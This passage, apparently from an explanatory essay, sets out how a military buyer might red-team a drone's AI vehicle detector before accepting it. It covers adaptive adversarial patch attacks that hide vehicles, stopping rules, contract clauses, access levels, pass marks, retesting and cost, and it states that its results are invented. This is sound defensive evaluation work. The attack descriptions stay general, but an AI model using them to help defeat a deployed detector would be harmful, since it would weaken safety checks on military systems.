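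The team scores this patch once on the sealed scenes, where it hides 90 vehicles, or 30 percent, so the product has failed. The team then spends up to five more days looking for related patches, so that the vendor doesn't block only this one.

Deciding when to stop is harder if no attack succeeds. The team may stop only when all of these conditions hold:

- it has used the full 30 days;
- it has tried at least three attacks that exploit different parts of the system;
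- the attacks pass the strength checks, such as succeeding when the patch has no size limit;
- the best attack has gained no more than three scenes in the last five days.

An attack that has already broken the limit doesn't need the strength checks, because its success shows that it was strong enough. If an attack is still improving or a check still fails, the testers get one extension:

> If the Government's attacks have not met the stopping conditions after 30 working days, the Government may extend the test once, by 10 working days. If the attacks still have not met those conditions, the result is inconclusive and does not show that the System meets the requirement.

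The government should pay for the extension unless the vendor caused the delay, for example by withholding access.

### Disputes over repeatability and fairness

Another team might have missed the low-contrast patch and passed the product. But anyone can repeat the successful attack, because the testers keep the patch, the code and the random seeds. The survivability manual's rules for reporting cyber tests are a good template. They require testers to report the time spent, the tools used and the result of every attempt, successful or not, along with time-stamped commands and the attacker's comments. Fixed tests aren't perfectly repeatable either. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems notes that tiny differences in input can change a model's output, so testers may be unable to recreate the same conditions.

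A failed search for an attack isn't strictly repeatable, because a second team may have a better idea. The log shows how thoroughly the first team searched, but the result still depends on skill and luck.

A vendor may also complain that its competitor faced a weaker team. The buyer can reduce this problem by giving each bidder the same team, the same number of days and the same strength checks, and by ranking bids only on the fixed attacks. The buyer then uses the adaptive phase to judge whether each product meets its own claim. Some unfairness remains, since a team may know more about one kind of filter than another.

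The contract should also limit what the vendor can dispute:

> The Government will give the Contractor each successful attack within 5 working days. The Contractor then has 10 working days to show that the attack exceeded the stated limits or used the wrong version of the System. The Contractor may not dispute an attack because it is unpublished or because an enemy is unlikely to think of it.

An outside referee, whom both sides choose before the test, settles any dispute.

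### Attacking with realistic access

A second team now has ten working days to attack the product without the first team's notes or access. The survivability manual lists several combinations of physical and remote access for cyber tests, and testers must try every one that applies. For the drone, the team first acts as an enemy who can only watch it from the ground, then as one who has captured it and can query its model but not extract the weights.

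This phase partly answers the objection that no real enemy would have the first team's knowledge. There is also a precedent for granting access in cyber testing. When testers can't break into a system, or it is too fragile to attack, they can use a "white card" to skip that step and test what an intruder could do next. Giving testers full access to a model similarly spares them the work of stealing it. Neither phase shows how much a particular enemy knows, so the buyer has to rely on intelligence for that.

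The product fails if the second team succeeds. A failure in the cooperative phase still stands if the second team doesn't succeed, but the buyer may treat that result as a reason to accept the product conditionally while the vendor corrects it.

The testers then print the strongest patches from both teams and fly the drone over real vehicles. Flights are expensive, so each patch gets only 60 passes. If the buyer wants 95 percent confidence that the drone meets the 10 percent limit, it may miss the vehicle at most once in those 60 passes, because a second miss would bring the confidence just below 95 percent.

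### Reaching a verdict

The vendor retrains the detector on low-contrast patches and resubmits it. The first team designs new attacks against it and scores them on new sealed scenes.

| Phase | Working days | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 5 | 12 misses | 4 misses |
| Adaptive attacks with full access | 30 | 90 misses | 17 misses |
| Strength checks | Within the 30 days | Not needed | Passed |
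| Second team with realistic access | 10 | Not run | 9 misses |
| Printed patches, worst result in 60 passes | 5 | Not run | 1 miss |
| Recommendation | | Return | Accept |

*All results are invented. Except for the printed patches, each figure is out of 300 scenes, and the pass mark is 21.*

The test report should state the result narrowly. Two specialists with full access and 30 working days found no patch that hid more than 17 of 300 vehicles. At 95 percent confidence, the best patch they found would hide no more than about 8 percent of vehicles in similar scenes. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends documenting the acceptable risk before deployment, so a named official should also sign for the risk that someone finds a better patch.

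The buyer needs to limit resubmissions. A system that misses exactly 10 percent of vehicles under the best attack has nearly a 5 percent chance of passing by luck on each attempt, and about a 21 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. One free resubmission is reasonable. After that, the vendor should pay for each test and face a stricter pass mark.

The 2026 manual has program staff write the contractor's duty to correct a rejected product into the contract. A suitable clause would be:

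> If the System exceeds the limit, the Contractor shall correct it at its own expense within 60 days. The Government will design new attacks against the corrected version.

### Retesting after a change

Under the 2026 manual, testers reassess a system after software releases, component changes and newly discovered attack techniques. A published attack on a similar filter can therefore trigger a retest even if the drone hasn't changed. Under the 2024 AI manual, testers also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model, either of which can mask gradients.

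> The Contractor shall notify the Government at least 30 days before changing the model's weights, the filter, any threshold, the image processing, the number format, or the hardware that runs the model. The Government may repeat any part of the test before accepting the change.

Under the survivability manual, testers reuse the previously approved plan to check that a change hasn't broken anything. For a defended model, replaying the old patches is a useful first check and may take only an hour. But after a change to the filter, those patches are only fixed attacks, since they weren't designed against the new version. Any change that the clause covers should also require at least ten days of new adaptive attacks. A change outside the clause, such as a new map display, needs only the replay.

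The expense is a serious objection. The first three attack phases take two people 45 working days, or 90 person-days. At an assumed $2,000 per person-day, that is $180,000 before flights and computing. This is reasonable for a large fleet but not for a handful of drones. To save money, the guidebook on AI-enabled systems suggests inviting bids with different levels of data sharing and having testers estimate how much time and money each level would save.

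Time is harder to save. The attack phases alone take nine weeks, about twice the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting leading AI models. AI agents can shorten the search, though they are less reliable when the defense is unfamiliar. If there is no time for a proper attack, the buyer can still accept the product, but should plan its use as if the filter didn't work.
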